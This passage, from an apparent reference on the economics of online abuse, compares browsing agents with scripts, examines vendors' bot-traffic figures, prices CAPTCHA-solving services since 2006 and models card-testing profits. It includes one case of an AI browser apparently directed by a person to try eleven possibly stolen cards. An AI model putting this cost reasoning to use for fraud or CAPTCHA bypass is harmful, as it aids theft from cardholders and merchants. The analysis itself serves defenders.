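A price check is a simple task, so the 1.9-cent row may fit it better than the 11-cent one. But the agent's errors add to the cost. If it got one check in five wrong and had to repeat it, the average cost would rise from 11 cents to 13.75 cents and the crossover would fall to 1,455.

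Whether an agent is cheaper than scripts depends on the number of tasks per site, since each site needs its own script. Suppose a small shop checks the prices of 10 products at 20 rivals every week. That makes 10,400 checks a year, or 520 per site. At 11 cents a check, the agent costs $1,144 a year, while 20 scripts at $200 each cost $4,000. A large retailer that checks 5,000 products every day on a single site makes 1.8 million checks a year. The agent would cost it about $200,000, while the script would cost $200 plus the servers.

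Frequent redesigns favour the agent further. If a site changes every month and each repair costs $50, the script's yearly cost rises to $600, and the point above which it is cheaper than the agent rises to about 5,500 checks. A script can also break without anyone noticing for days, although an agent's misreading of a new page can also go unnoticed.

Agents have a bigger advantage over people. At a wage of $15 an hour, 11 cents pays for 26 seconds of work, and at $3 an hour it pays for a little over two minutes. Any web task that takes a person longer than that costs less with an agent, provided somebody would otherwise pay a person to do it. An agent may take several minutes on a long task, but one person can run many agents at once.

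For small-scale abuse, the fall in c is therefore uneven. An agent costs more per attempt than a script that already works on a large site. But where people did the work by hand, or nobody had thought the site worth a script, an agent can lower the cost per attempt from a dollar or more to a few cents. Agents therefore matter most for jobs that are small, varied or often changing.

### Agents that leave a script behind

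An agent can be an alternative to a script, but it can also produce one. Browser Use sells this as a "skill": after an agent has completed a task once, the customer can save the steps and replay them. AI Tools Atlas, a software directory, says replays have no per-step model charge. Browser Use lists skills at $2.00 to create and 2 cents per run.

After about 22 runs, the saved version is cheaper than an agent that costs 11 cents a task, since 2.00 / (0.11 − 0.02) is 22.2. It is cheaper than the $200 script up to 9,900 runs. The small shop with 20 rivals would pay $40 to save the steps and $208 to replay them, a total of $248 instead of $1,144 with the agent.

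The arithmetic is rough because the 11 cents covers only the model, while the 2 cents is a selling price that includes the company's margin. The saved version also saves no money on a simple task that an agent can do for 1.9 cents. Saved steps can break when the site changes, but repairing them is cheap. The agent can do the task again and save the new steps, and Browser Use does not charge for refinements.

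The saved version lowers F, the fixed cost in the campaign formula that has kept scripts away from small sites. If preparing a site costs $2, scripts become attractive on much smaller sites, and the difference between a cheap agent and a cheap script no longer matters much. The price of the model then limits the abuser only during the first few runs on each site.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

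The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, a company that protects websites, divides 2025 web traffic into 47% human, 40% "bad bots" and 13% "good bots". The automated share was therefore 53%, up from 51% in the previous year's report. Thales also reports that AI-driven bot attacks rose from 2 million blocked requests a day to 25 million.

According to a footnote to that last figure, Thales expanded its coverage of AI bots in 2025, so part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of bot. At 25 million a day, AI bot requests come to about 9 billion a year, or roughly one in 1,900 of the 17.2 trillion bot requests Thales blocked in 2025. Of the AI traffic that Thales could recognise, 85% came from crawlers gathering text to train models and 15% from programs that fetch pages when a user asks for something, so most of it did not come from browsing agents.

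HUMAN Security, which also sells protection against bots, measured agents separately. Its report, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), found that traffic from AI agents and browsers with built-in agents grew 7,851% in a year, to nearly 80 times its earlier volume, though the company notes that the 2024 volume was very low. In December 2025 agents still produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of automated traffic. Even if every bot in Thales' 53% had been an AI system, agents at that rate would have made up less than 1% of the web's traffic.

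About 77% of that agent traffic went to product and search pages, and 2.3% reached a checkout. Most of it looks like shopping, but HUMAN's researchers found someone using an AI browser to try several payment cards. The figures are a year old, and agents have become cheaper and more common since, so the share is probably higher now.

### How the counts are made

Before a company can count anything, it has to decide whether each visitor is a person. Some bots identify themselves in the name they send with each request, and others can be detected by their behaviour or network. Both methods miss many bots. HUMAN found that many requests claiming to come from well-known AI companies' crawlers did not come from those companies' computers, and Thales warns that much AI traffic neither identifies itself nor triggers a check. Detection systems also wrongly hindered 7% to 15% of real traffic, according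 to a University of Bamberg study cited in Osmonbekov (2026), *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

Estimates of bot traffic depend just as much on what is counted. Osmonbekov reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages to bots in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter. The second figure is probably lower because a person's browser also loads the images, fonts and scripts on each page, while many bots take only the text.

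Thales and HUMAN have data only from the sites they protect, and a business that buys protection against bots probably attracts more of them than most businesses do. HUMAN notes that its data do not represent the whole internet. Classifying bots as good or bad also involves judgement. Thales counts scrapers as bad and AI crawlers as good, although a price-comparison scraper may be lawful and a crawler may be unwelcome. Nearly 12% of the AI crawler sessions in Thales's data ran into rules that site owners had written themselves.

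Both companies have a reason to present the problem as large. Thales advertises its bot-protection product on its report's download page, and HUMAN Security calls itself "the trust layer" for a web full of agents. Their counts may still be accurate, and they know more about this traffic than almost anyone else. But this incentive helps explain why HUMAN lists the 7,851% among its key findings and leaves the 1.7% for a later chapter.

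On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with nothing to sell, also reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

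The notice concerns break-ins at organisations, where one success can be worth thousands of dollars, so it isn't evidence about coupons or fake accounts. It is relevant to the price of automation, because people who buy stolen access to a model may pay less than the published price, in which case the cost tables overstate their costs.

### Why traffic says little about profit

An abuser earns money only from successes, but the vendors also count blocked requests towards the bad-bot share, and these can multiply when defences improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an abuser wants 100 successes a day and each attempt takes 20 requests. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the abuser makes 1,000 attempts and sends 20,000 requests. If better defences cut the success rate to one in fifty, the same 100 successes take 5,000 attempts and 100,000 requests. Bad-bot traffic and the abuser's costs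 have both risen fivefold, while the abuser's income is unchanged.

Requests also differ in value. Copying a large catalogue may take millions of requests worth a tiny fraction of a cent each, whereas claiming a $10 sign-up bonus may take a few dozen, so a total request count mostly measures scraping. Counting Storm's emails would likewise have made its pharmacy campaign look like a very big business.

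Prices are better evidence because they reflect what buyers expect to earn. HUMAN tracks what criminals charge for stolen accounts. It takes a rise as a sign that protections are working and accounts have become scarce, and a fall as a sign that attackers have found a way in. A fall could also mean that buyers have lost interest, so interpreting the price requires a second figure, such as the number of accounts sold or the losses companies report.

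## CAPTCHAs as a price on automation, from the first puzzles to 2026

A CAPTCHA is a test on a web page meant to be easy for people and hard for software. CAPTCHAs began as a barrier, but within a few years abusers could pay people to solve them. Researchers can trace the price of getting past a CAPTCHA back to 2006, and since about 2010 it has usually been a fraction of a cent per answer.

### A test that software could not pass

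CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The early version asked visitors to a site to type a few distorted letters. The founding paper, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), proposed building such tests on tasks that AI researchers had not yet solved. A test would protect the site until someone wrote a program that passed it reliably, and that program would solve an open problem in AI.

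*How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares CAPTCHAs to cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody can feasibly solve. But an attacker can hire people to answer CAPTCHAs for a machine, while hiring people doesn't help to break a good cipher.

At first, software was less of a threat to CAPTCHAs than one might expect, because a site can cheaply switch to a new puzzle and the attacker must then write new software to read it. Defenders against viruses are in the opposite position, since they have to recognise each new virus an attacker makes. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) tested a program written for one widely used puzzle. The program read 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people read 75 to 90%. By late January 2010 the provider had changed the puzzle again.

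The researchers calculated when a CAPTCHA-solving program would pay for itself, assuming it cost $10,000 to write. Human solvers cost 50 cents per thousand answers, so the program would need 20 million correct answers to break even, or more than 65 million attempts at 30% accuracy. Providers changed their puzzles long before that. The owner of one solving service, who had experimented with software, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time."

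### Paid workers turn the barrier into a fee

The earliest evidence of paid CAPTCHA solving that Motoyama and colleagues found was an advertisement that a security company described in September 2006. Applicants bid about one cent per puzzle, or $10 per thousand. Services that solved CAPTCHAs for a fee appeared soon afterwards, collecting orders from many customers and passing the puzzles to workers over the internet.

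Anyone who can read a few letters can solve CAPTCHAs, so employers looked for the cheapest labour. Hiring moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, and typical pay per thousand CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010.

The researchers bought answers from eight CAPTCHA-solving services over about five months, starting in September 2009, to measure what customers got for their money. They collected around 7,500 puzzles from each of 25 popular websites, added those of one large CAPTCHA provider, and sent a puzzle to every service every five minutes. They never used the answers on the sites. They had no list of correct solutions, so they counted the most common answer as right. They checked about a thousand puzzles by hand and found that this method had an error rate of roughly 8%, so a difference of one or two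 percentage points in accuracy between services means little.

The eight CAPTCHA-solving services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Half of all answers came back within 14 seconds and three quarters within 20, fast enough for most websites. Seven services answered 86 to 89% of puzzles correctly, and the eighth, which charged $6.50 per thousand, about 80%. Accuracy depended little on price, and the two services that charged $1 did nearly as well as the one that charged $20. Some expensive services had commission deals with software makers who sent them customers, which probably explains how they kept their prices up. Two of the eight closed during the study, and the researchers suspected that cheaper competitors were the cause.

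The researchers also signed up as workers at two of the sites that supply these services. They sent each puzzle back to the same service as paying customers, so that other workers solved it and the total number of solved puzzles did not rise. One site paid 50 to 75 cents per thousand puzzles and the other paid $1. As of 1 December 2009, the hundred best-paid workers at the first site had earned an average of $106.31 in a month. A month later, after the site had cut its bonuses, the average was $47.32, roughly what low-paid textile workers in Asia earned.

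To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles in 14 languages that asked for the current time. Most workers copied out the question. Of the 1,583 who gave a time, 78% were in China's time zone.

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs had succeeded in their original purpose, since no program could solve them in general, but could not keep automated visitors out. For a determined abuser, they were "an acceptable cost of doing business". A CAPTCHA therefore lowers the profit on each attempt by the price of an answer, and stops only the attempts that would earn less than that price.

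Using *Spamalytics* measurements of Storm's pharmacy emails, the researchers estimated that each spam message earned roughly a thousandth of a cent. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a new email account costs a tenth of a cent, which the spammer recovers after about 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account after 50, the spammer loses money. The income estimate comes from a single campaign that did not use webmail accounts, and the researchers advised treating it with caution.

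A site can use the same calculation to decide when to add a stronger check. Phone codes and account reviews cost more than CAPTCHAs and annoy more people, so a site does best to save them for when an abuser would start to profit. Google worked roughly this way in 2010, asking for a text-message code only after a visitor had passed a CAPTCHA and then done something unusual, such as opening several accounts from one internet address.

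### What the fee does to the break-even value

The fee is part of the automation cost, because it pays for labour or software. If f stands for the fee and c for the rest of the automation cost, the formula becomes

Break-even value = (c + f + k) / p

Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten attempts succeeds. Excluding the CAPTCHA, each attempt costs 0.2 cents for a script with cheap inputs and 7 cents for a browsing agent with more expensive inputs.

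| Fee per thousand answers | Fee per attempt | Break-even value, script | Break-even value, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CAPTCHA | 0 | 2 cents | 70 cents |
| $1 | 0.1 cents | 3 cents | 71 cents |
| $2 | 0.2 cents | 4 cents | 72 cents |
| $10 | 1 cent | 12 cents | 80 cents |

At the 2007 price, the CAPTCHA made a script's break-even value six times as high, because a script's attempts otherwise cost almost nothing. At $2, it only doubles the script's break-even value. It raises the agent's by less than 3%, because the agent's attempts already cost several cents each.

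Wrong answers can raise the break-even value more than the fee does. If the service answers 87% of puzzles correctly, charges $2 per thousand correct answers, and a wrong answer ruins the attempt, the agent's success rate falls from 10% to 8.7% and its break-even value rises by 12 cents, to about 82 cents. The fee accounts for only 2 of those cents. The rest comes from the inputs used up in attempts that wrong answers ruined.

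### Prices after 2010

| Date | Workers' pay per thousand | Customers' fee per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Up to about $10 | |
| 2009–10 | 50 cents to $1 | $1 to $20, commonly $2 |
| 2012 (one service) | 35 cents to $1 | 70 cents to $1 |
| 2023 | 26 cents to $1 (one service) | 40 cents to $3.99 |
| 2026 | | $1 to $4 |

The 2012 figures come from Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, which used them to calculate a worker's daily earnings. Someone who solves six puzzles a minute for eight hours completes 2,880 and earns between about $1 and $2.88.

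Jin and colleagues compared the 2023 prices of five CAPTCHA-solving services and tested each for a day on several kinds of CAPTCHA. Distorted letters cost 40 cents to $1.39 per thousand, and newer puzzles mostly cost between 60 cents and $4. Most success rates were around 90%. The fee for the newest kind had therefore stayed at one to a few dollars per thousand, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes prices of $1 to $4 as stable. American consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2023, so a constant fee fell in real terms.

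Nearly all of the fall in price happened before 2010, as services found the cheapest workers. After that, the price per puzzle hardly moved even though the puzzles grew harder. A harder puzzle does raise the fee a little. When one large site introduced a test with pictures of cats and dogs in December 2009, a service in the 2010 study was offering answers five weeks later at $4 per thousand, twice its normal price.

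Software is also competing with human workers again. The cheapest of the five services that Jin and colleagues tested advertises that it uses no people, and they concluded from its speed and consistency that the claim was true. That undermines the 2010 argument that programs could not earn back their cost before the puzzle changed. Modern image recognition needs less work for each new puzzle, and many sites now use the same few CAPTCHA providers, so one program can serve customers attacking thousands of sites.

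According to *COGNITION* (2025), a correct answer from a general-purpose AI model costs under 10 cents for many kinds of puzzle and 10 to 100 times as much for others, so a specialised service charging a fraction of a cent was probably still cheaper.

### What the buyers wanted

The price of a CAPTCHA-solving service reveals little about what its customers do with the answers. *C-FRAME*, a study by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, identified the websites those customers targeted. With modern CAPTCHAs, a service must tell its workers which website a puzzle belongs to, so the researchers ran four worker accounts at two services and recorded the addresses without solving any puzzles. In 92 days between March and August 2023, they logged 425,257 requests to solve puzzles from 1,417 sites.

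Three researchers spent more than 200 hours working out the purpose of the requests, site by site. Their 34 categories can be regrouped to fit the kinds of abuse in this reference:

| Apparent purpose | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk accounts and spam on social media, games, dating, email and hosting sites | 327,242 | 77% |
| Coupons, trials and other offers | 11,345 | 2.7% |
| Copying public records, prices, articles and other data | 7,986 | 1.9% |
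| Card fraud, largely involving gift cards | 307 | 0.07% |
| Everything else, including unidentified requests | 78,377 | 18% |

Twitter alone drew more than half of all requests, most of them apparently from people creating accounts in bulk. The data cover only abuse that runs into a CAPTCHA and whose operator pays one of these two services, so the small share for cards doesn't show that card fraud is rare. Nine tenths of the requests came from just one of the two services, while *Towards Understanding the Security of Modern Image Captchas* counted 152 solving services in 2019. Nguyen and colleagues also could not tell which attempts succeeded, since a site may turn away a visitor who has passed its CAPTCHA.

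Customers paid $1 to $4 per thousand answers at the time, so all 425,257 requests would have cost about $425 to $1,700. The 11,345 requests aimed at offers would have cost at most about $45. That is so little compared with even a small sign-up bonus that the fee can hardly limit this kind of abuse. Other inputs, the size of the offers or the site's later checks must matter more.

Demand also rose and fell with the value of a success. Requests for ticket sites surged when sales opened for Taylor Swift's concerts in Brazil and Coldplay's in Europe, and requests for sites that pay out legal settlements came just before the deadline for claims. Some buyers had ordinary purposes, such as collecting court, tax and licensing records from government websites, but they pay the same fee as fraudsters to get past a CAPTCHA.

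### What puzzles cost ordinary users

CAPTCHAs also take up legitimate users' time. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) examined 200 of the most popular websites and found CAPTCHAs on 120. They also recruited 1,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who solved 14,000 puzzles of ten types. The average time ranged from 3.6 seconds for ticking a box to 42.7 seconds for the slowest type. Older people took longer, by about 0.09 seconds per year of age.

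In the main study, half of the participants knew their job was to solve CAPTCHAs. The other half thought they were testing account forms, and a CAPTCHA appeared when they pressed submit. The second group took 27% longer on average to solve it. In most earlier studies, participants knew what they were there to do, so those studies may have understated how long a CAPTCHA takes someone who is busy with something else.

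In a second study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) left before the end. People in the account-form version were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had come to solve puzzles, and nearly half of those who left that version did so before solving the first puzzle. Doubling the pay halved the number who left the account-form version but raised the number who left the other by half. The increase is hard to explain and suggests that groups of 100 were too small for firm conclusions.

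The 30% doesn't measure how many customers a shop would lose, because participants faced ten puzzles in a row for modest pay and had no use for the accounts. The study also had no group without CAPTCHAs to show how many would have left anyway. But it supports the general complaint that puzzles drive people away, and site owners act on that complaint.

The charge is badly aimed, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a site receives 1,000 sign-ups, of which 900 come from real people and 100 from one abuser, and that a puzzle takes 20 seconds. The real people spend five hours on it between them. The abuser spends 20 cents. When the fee was $10 per thousand, the abuser would have spent $1 for the same five hours. As solving became cheaper, sites that kept their puzzles got less protection from the same effort by their users, and the harder puzzles they brought in to keep up with software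 took longer. (The total time that people lose to CAPTCHAs belongs with the other costs of abuse, under who pays.)

### From puzzles to background scores

By 2014, programs could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, better than the people in Searles and colleagues' study. Sites could no longer stop programs by making the letters harder to read, because the added distortion would have stopped customers first.

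In 2013 and 2014, Google began moving to a CAPTCHA that tracked how a visitor behaved on the page. Many people only had to tick a box saying they were not a robot, while those who looked suspicious got a picture puzzle. Google released a version with no puzzle in 2018, and Cloudflare released its own in 2022.

Such a system runs in the background and estimates the risk that a visitor is a bot. It may consider mouse movements, the browser, the internet address and earlier visits. Google's version gives the site a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides whether to let the visitor in, ask for more proof or refuse. Many of the remaining puzzles serve partly to collect behavioural data for the same kind of judgement. Jin and colleagues note that background scoring departs from the original definition of a CAPTCHA, since the visitor no longer has to do anything that software can't.

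*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift from puzzles to scores mainly to two problems: puzzles drive users away, and a single test reveals less than a whole visit. The researchers searched the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786. Two thirds of those sites used a score without a puzzle. The number of sites with CAPTCHAs must be higher, because many place them only on sign-up or payment pages.

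Tests in 2026 showed that paid solvers pass visible puzzles for a few dollars or less per thousand but do much worse against systems that score visitors in the background.

A puzzle that workers can answer adds a fee to an abuser's costs, while a score that turns away some attempts lowers the success rate, p. In the agent example above, with a fee of $2 per thousand answers, halving the success rate from 10% to 5% raises the break-even value from 72 cents to $1.44. The fee alone would have to rise to $74 per thousand, 37 times the assumed price, to have the same effect. Like any failed attempt, a rejected one costs the abuser most when the other inputs are expensive.

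Scores also have drawbacks. Someone who fails a puzzle knows it and can try again, but a person with a low score may only find that a page doesn't work. A stricter threshold blocks more bots but also more customers, and the site usually can't tell afterwards which were which. Abusers can also try to look like ordinary visitors, so a gap between the scores of bots and people in one year's tests may be smaller the next.

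### Which attempts the fee still stops

Websites still use CAPTCHAs sixteen years after Motoyama and colleagues showed how little it cost to get past them. Stefan Savage, a co-author, explained why in a comment under the Krebs article. He called a CAPTCHA "a filter that increases the transaction cost", which removes abusers with inefficient businesses and leaves fewer cases for more expensive checks.

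At $2 per thousand, a CAPTCHA stops any attempt that earns less than a fifth of a cent on average. That probably includes posting advertising links on a blog that hardly anyone reads, and much scraping if the site asks for a CAPTCHA often enough. Copying a million pages with a CAPTCHA on each would cost $2,000, and few collections of data are worth that. But a site that put a CAPTCHA on every page would also drive away ordinary readers.

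As the fee for solving a thousand CAPTCHAs fell from $10 to $1 or $2, attempts worth between a tenth of a cent and one cent became worth paying for, and CAPTCHAs have since stopped only the least valuable attempts. There are so many of these that removing CAPTCHAs would let in far more traffic than you would expect from the low fee.

Browsing agents weaken this filter because the CAPTCHA fee is small next to the cost of running the agent. An agent that works from the page costs 2 to 11 cents for a short task, and a CAPTCHA answer costs 0.1 to 0.4 cents, so the fee adds 1% to 20% to the cost of automation alone. Anyone who expects to earn back the cost of the agent can also afford the CAPTCHA. To deter agents, a CAPTCHA therefore has to make attempts fail, and newer checks are mostly designed to lower the success rate or raise the cost of other inputs.

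## Card testing

Card testers had cheap automation long before browsing agents existed, so cheaper software saves them little. Their earnings depend mainly on how much more a working card record sells for than an unchecked one, and on how often banks and card networks block the tests.

### What a check adds to the price

*Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues) analyses the leaked database of a shop that sold stolen cards, covering January 2015 to January 2019. The shop listed over 19 million cards, sold about 40% of them and took in almost $104 million, or roughly $14 per card sold. Because stolen cards may no longer work, buyers could have most kinds checked for 50 cents after buying them, and the shop automatically refunded the price of any card that failed.

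The shop therefore carried most of the risk of dead cards itself. Sellers can also check cards before offering them. According to Intel 471's *How card fraud is powered by underground card checkers* (2025), markets and their vendors can charge more when a high share of their cards work. (Intel 471 sells research on criminal markets.)

Let w be the price of a record known to work, u the price of an unchecked one, and q the chance that an unchecked record works. A tester gains w − u on each record that works, so the average gain is q × (w − u), less the u that the tester loses on each dead record:

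q × (w − u) − (1 − q) × u = q × w − u

For a guessed card number, u is zero and the gain is simply q × w.

Buyers pay less than q × w for an unchecked record because a dead card wastes their time and because they suspect that some "unchecked" records have already failed a test. Testers earn the difference.

Testing can also destroy what the tester hopes to sell, since a test payment sometimes sets off the bank's fraud alarm and locks the card. If d is the share of working cards lost in this way, then

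Profit per record = q × (1 − d) × w − u − (c + k)

Here k excludes the card record, which u already covers. As an invented example, suppose half the records work, a working record sells for $12, an unchecked record costs $4, and the test locks 10% of working cards. Automation costs 1 cent per test and the remaining inputs cost 5 cents.

| Change | Profit per record |
|---|---|
| None | $1.34 |
| Automation becomes free | $1.35 |
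| An agent at 11 cents replaces the script | $1.24 |
| The test locks 20% of working cards | $0.74 |
| 45% of records work | $0.80 |
| A working record sells for $10.80 | $0.80 |
| An unchecked record costs $4.50 | $0.84 |

Free automation adds a single cent. A fall of five percentage points in the share of working cards takes away 54.

### Software already did the work

Intel 471 describes a checking service that was allegedly founded in 2005 and that US authorities shut down in 2023. Prosecutors say it ran 16 million checks in nine months of 2018, or one every 1.5 seconds. It ran at least 17 million more in the 13 months from September 2021, and its operator allegedly made at least $18 million. Running the 2018 checks with a browsing agent at 2 cents each would have cost $320,000, far more than using a script.

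Testers have to set up a script for each site, and they change sites often. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* counts more than 1,350 merchants whose payment systems criminals used for testing in 2025. The company, which sells information on such threats, had not seen 94% of those merchants abused before. It also found at least 27 million card records that had passed through public testing channels. Dividing the records by the merchants gives about 20,000 records per merchant. At that volume, a script that cost $600 to write would add only 3 cents per record.

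The division is rough because the two counts come from different data and Recorded Future sees only part of the trade. Some merchants probably handled a few hundred tests and others hundreds of thousands. An agent might save money at the merchants with the fewest tests, but a few cents matter little when a working card record sells for several dollars.

Guessing card numbers is different, because most guesses fail and the tester pays for all of them. NordVPN, which sells privacy software, puts the price of a stolen American card at $11.51 and a Canadian one at $5.88. At 2 cents per attempt, an agent would need one working card in about 575 guesses to cover its model costs at the American price, and one in 294 at the Canadian price. The required success rate is actually higher, because a guessed number comes without the owner's name and address and so should sell for less. Guessing in bulk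 requires attempts that cost a small fraction of a cent, and current agents cost far more than that.

Agents could still bring in people who can't write a script, but Intel 471 concludes that card shops with built-in checking had already made this kind of fraud easy for beginners. At the shop that Aliapoulios and colleagues studied, a buyer could have a card checked for 50 cents.

### Visa's figures from 2024 to 2026

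In August 2024 Visa (2024) put fraud losses from enumeration, the mass, brute-force form of card testing, at $1.1 billion a year. It gave the figure while announcing rules that count enumeration against acquirers. The company has since reported these changes:

| Period | Attack volume | Visa's blocking | Losses, against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | | 13% more distinct attacks blocked | Down 16% |
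| January to June 2026 | Up 35% on a year earlier | 200% more transactions blocked than in the previous half-year | Down 21.4% |

The first row comes from Visa's spring report of May 2026, and the second row from figures Visa (2026) announced on 18 November. If losses had been $1.1 billion a year before these two falls, they would now be about $0.9 billion.

Together, the 2026 figures mean that the same volume of testing led to about 42% less fraud than a year earlier (0.786 / 1.35 = 0.58). Visa credits its own blocking for much of this drop, which is plausible because a card network sees attempts at every shop that takes its cards, while a single merchant sees only those at its own checkout.

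The tripling of blocked transactions does not by itself show that fewer tests got through, because that also depends on how many Visa was blocking before. Suppose that testers made 100 attempts in one period and 135 in the next, and that Visa blocked three times as many in the later period. If it had blocked 40 at first, it would now block 120, and the number getting through would fall from 60 to 15. If it had blocked only 5, it would now block 15, and the number getting through would rise from 95 to 120. Visa also compared volume with a year earlier but blocking with six months earlier. Some of the extra blocked transactions may be testers trying again after a refusal.

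The fall in losses is better evidence, because cardholders tend to report fraud whether or not Visa noticed the test that came before it. But Visa can count a loss as enumeration fraud only if it knows that someone tested the card; otherwise the loss goes into another category. Recorded enumeration losses would therefore fall if Visa either stopped more attacks or missed more of them.

There is little outside evidence. Adams (2026), in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*, reports that Adyen, a Dutch payment processor, also saw overall declines in payments crime. This fits Visa's account, but it covers far more than card testing and comes from another payments company. Adyen added that the threat was moving towards AI and hard-to-spot abuse by consumers.

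Visa also describes criminals shifting from targeting payment systems to targeting people. It identified $1.4 billion in potential scams in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the previous six months, according to *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. Recorded Future thinks scams in which shoppers pay a fake store grew because better checks had made unauthorised payments more expensive to carry out. If so, part of the fall in enumeration losses reflects fraud that moved elsewhere.

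Paul Fabara, Visa's chief risk officer, said in November that AI is "changing the economics of fraud". According to Visa, AI lets criminals carry out existing attacks faster, more precisely and on a larger scale, but has created no entirely new kinds of fraud. Card testing was already fast and large-scale, so criminals probably gain less from AI there than in scams, where people used to write the messages and hold the conversations.

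### A year between test and sale

Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined card data recovered from two criminal markets and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa's explanation is that criminals hold cards back until victims and banks have stopped watching closely, a delay that complicates the profit calculation.

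Holding a working card record is expensive for the seller. Suppose that a record sells for $12 today, that banks replace a fifth of such cards within a year, and that the seller could earn 50% a year by investing the money elsewhere. Selling the record a year from now is then worth 12 × 0.8 / 1.5, or $6.40, today. The price would have to rise to $22.50 for waiting to pay as well as selling at once. The check that showed the card worked also becomes outdated, so a careful buyer will want a new one.

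Expiry is a smaller risk to the seller than the bank replacing the card first. IT-Online quotes a researcher's estimate that about 87% of the stolen cards observed would stay usable for more than 12 months. Visa alerts issuers to accounts that it believes testers have confirmed, and an issuer has plenty of time to replace a card that is valid for another year. If it does so before the card is sold, the successful test earns the seller nothing.

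Perhaps few sellers wait on purpose. Recorded Future notes that both markets gave away large sets of cards to attract customers. A market would naturally give away its oldest and least saleable stock, so the recovered data may be poor evidence of how long sellers hold cards they expect to sell.

Some of the links could also be coincidence. An attack that runs through a long series of numbers will test many live cards, including some that thieves later steal in another way. The 85% to 93% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all cards went through an enumeration attack in the same period.

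If a year or more often passes between test and theft, the losses in Visa's figures for the first half of 2026 came partly from tests in 2025 or earlier. The 35% rise in attack volume would then increase losses mainly in 2027, unless banks replace the confirmed cards first.

### One AI browser and eleven cards

The best public evidence of an agent in card testing is a single case. *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse* (Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI browser that tried to add eleven cards to one retail account over two days and tried six times to complete a payment. HUMAN Security, the researchers' employer, blocked every card payment, but the last attempt succeeded because it used the account's loyalty points instead.

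The researchers call this "potential carding abuse" and do not say they confirmed the cards were stolen. An ordinary customer rarely has eleven cards to try, so suspicion is reasonable. They say the case is not isolated but describe no others. The post ends with an advertisement for a HUMAN product that monitors agents.

Even if the suspicion is right, eleven cards in two days is far fewer than the 58,000 checks a day that the service in the Intel 471 article ran in 2018. The timing of the attempts suggested to HUMAN's researchers that a person was directing the agent for at least part of the session, which is an expensive way to test cards. The loyalty points hint that agents could be used more profitably to spend whatever value an account already holds, and the researchers expect account abuse to be an early criminal use of agents.

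In its 2025 report, Visa counted a 477% increase in mentions of "AI Agent" on underground forums. Forum posts take little effort to write, though, and the increase doesn't show whether anyone made money using agents.

### What limits card testing now

Card numbers are plentiful. Recorded Future found 142 million stolen card records for sale in 2025, down 19% from 2024, and a similar number exposed for free, up 26%, so the total hardly changed. Some of the free records are by-products of testing, because the channels that offer testing expose the cards people submit.

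Records that suit online fraud are harder to find. In the shop that Aliapoulios and colleagues studied, 60% of the cards never sold, though prices started at 21 cents. Almost all of the stock was magnetic-stripe data, which is used to make copies of cards for in-person purchases. The shop sold 83% of the small share that suited online fraud, and it seemed unable to get more even though it paid sellers a higher commission. By 2025 the mix had reversed, and only 15% of the records for sale could be used in person. But many of the free records lack the name and address that online fraud usually requires, so a long list of numbers can still contain few worth testing.

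Large breaches could ease that shortage. According to The New Statesman, Visa recovered over 1,200% more card credentials from data breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months. One or two very large breaches can produce a jump like that, and the figure covers only the cards Visa finds. If complete records become cheaper, u falls and testing them becomes more profitable, with or without agents.

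Testers who guess card numbers pay nothing for them, and their main limit is the success rate. Blocking by the card network lowers that rate at every shop at once. A tester whom Visa recognises at one merchant can't count on going unrecognised at the next, and cheap software doesn't change that. Blocking also lowers the return on purchased cards, because each refused test wastes a card record or leaves the tester unsure whether the card works.

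Agents could weaken this limit indirectly if many honest customers start shopping with them. Visa and Mastercard already run programmes that let agents pay on a customer's behalf. An automated checkout is a useful sign of fraud while few real customers use one. Once many do, a network that blocks every suspicious agent will also refuse genuine sales, so it may have to let more doubtful attempts through. Recorded Future expects merchants and banks to bear higher fraud losses until the controls on agent payments mature.

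Issuers can reduce testers' profits by replacing confirmed cards sooner. With the invented numbers above, a tester who bought unchecked records would start to lose money if banks locked or replaced about a third of the working cards before sale, up from the 10% assumed at the start. No plausible fall in the price of a browsing agent would make up for that.

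## Coupon, sign-up bonus and free-trial abuse

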